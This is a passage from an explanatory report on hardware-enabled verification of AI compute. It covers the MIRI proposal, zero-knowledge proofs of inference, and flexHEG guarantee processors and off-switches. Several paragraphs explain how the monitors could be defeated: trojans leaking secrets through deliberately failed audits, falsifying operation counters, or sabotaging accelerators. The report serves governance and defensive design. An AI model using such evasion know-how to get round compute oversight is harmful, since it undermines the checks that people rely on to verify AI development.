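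A failed comparison can leak information, because a trojan in the verifier's cluster could read a secret and deliberately give a wrong verdict, which blocks the release. Cankaya counts this as one bit per event and proposes a limit on such faults. The limit has to be strict, because the choice of which audit to spoil also carries information. One fault among 1,000 audits can convey about 10 bits, and ten faults can convey about 78.

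### Proofs as a later option

Zero-knowledge proofs are Cankaya's "plan B". The prover would make the proofs on its own machines, so no device under the verifier's control would handle secret data. Xia and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions rather than on trust in a chip vendor.

Cankaya's main reservation about proofs is the time and computation they need. The draft cites zkLLM. *Sable* takes about a seventeenth as much time per token as zkLLM, though with a different model and a newer GPU. Proofs of random samples may therefore become practical sooner than the draft's examples suggest.

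Proving ordinary floating-point inference exactly remains a problem because the proof would have to reproduce every rounding step. Most current proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, and a trojan in the chip that makes the proofs could still leak the weights.

MIRI's complete system is still a proposal, though several of its components exist in some form. The draft is undated but cites research from June 2026.

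| Component | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that copy network traffic | Commercial products, including 60 devices at the Frankfurt stock exchange | A tested version for two parties that distrust each other's chips |
| Filter for messages hidden in network traffic | A programmable switch from Rice University | A version with its logic fixed in an FPGA |
| Exact reruns | Software that reproduces the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small language model | A fast version |
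| Checks before release | TrustGuard, an FPGA prototype with one trusted checker and 3,543 lines of hardware code | The version with several mutually distrusting parties |
| Checks that memory holds no hidden data | First experiments by Amodo Design, an engineering company | A way to distinguish one server's memory from another's by response time |

Cankaya's target is for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

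### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) depend on building a device that all sides can trust, an approach Cankaya advises against. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set out an early version of the idea. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million for research on it, including a recommended $233,000 for Worcester Polytechnic Institute, where Ganji works, and the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

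*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two main components. A guarantee processor monitors how an accelerator is used and checks that use against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from tampering. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it. They estimate that encrypting the traffic between linked H100s would take about 3% of each chip's computing power, and encrypting all memory traffic about 11%. Dedicated circuits might lower these figures.

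Controlling the data path does not reveal what happens inside the accelerator. One proposed guarantee is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. The guarantee processor could read that number from the accelerator's counters, but a trojan could falsify them. Power measurements would give a rough second estimate.

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it chose the unit at random, it would have about a 1 in 192 chance of catching a single error.

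Ganji's team is working on proofs that could close this gap. In her example, the accelerator proves to a secure processor that it is only classifying images. The proof could be sent in a single short message without revealing the user's data. The hard part is producing it quickly enough, as it is for *Sable* and FlashProve. Ganji said in May 2025 that she might have a demonstration at the next meeting, but no published result appears to have followed.

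The guarantee processor could also have a trojan. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and scanning randomly chosen chips, although scans can miss altered doping or lookalike cells. They also suggest running its logic on an FPGA in varying arrangements, so that a trojan's designer cannot predict where to attack, or using three processors from different makers and taking a majority vote. However, a compromised extra processor might be able to sabotage the accelerator.

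An off-switch creates a similar risk. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of security blocks inside each accelerator, so that an attacker cannot easily bypass them all. The blocks would be part of the accelerator's silicon, so this design assumes a trustworthy manufacturer. Anyone who gained control of the authorisation keys could also use the blocks to stop the chips.

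In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne cited a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use. The full system was still only planned, and they expected it to cost between $10 million and $100 million. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described flexHEG as a proposed architecture, and nobody appears to have published a complete device since.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected accelerators in frontier AI development. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, that would mean around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Replacing network cards in existing machines could be quicker. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects older chips to remain in use for years with few or no guarantees.
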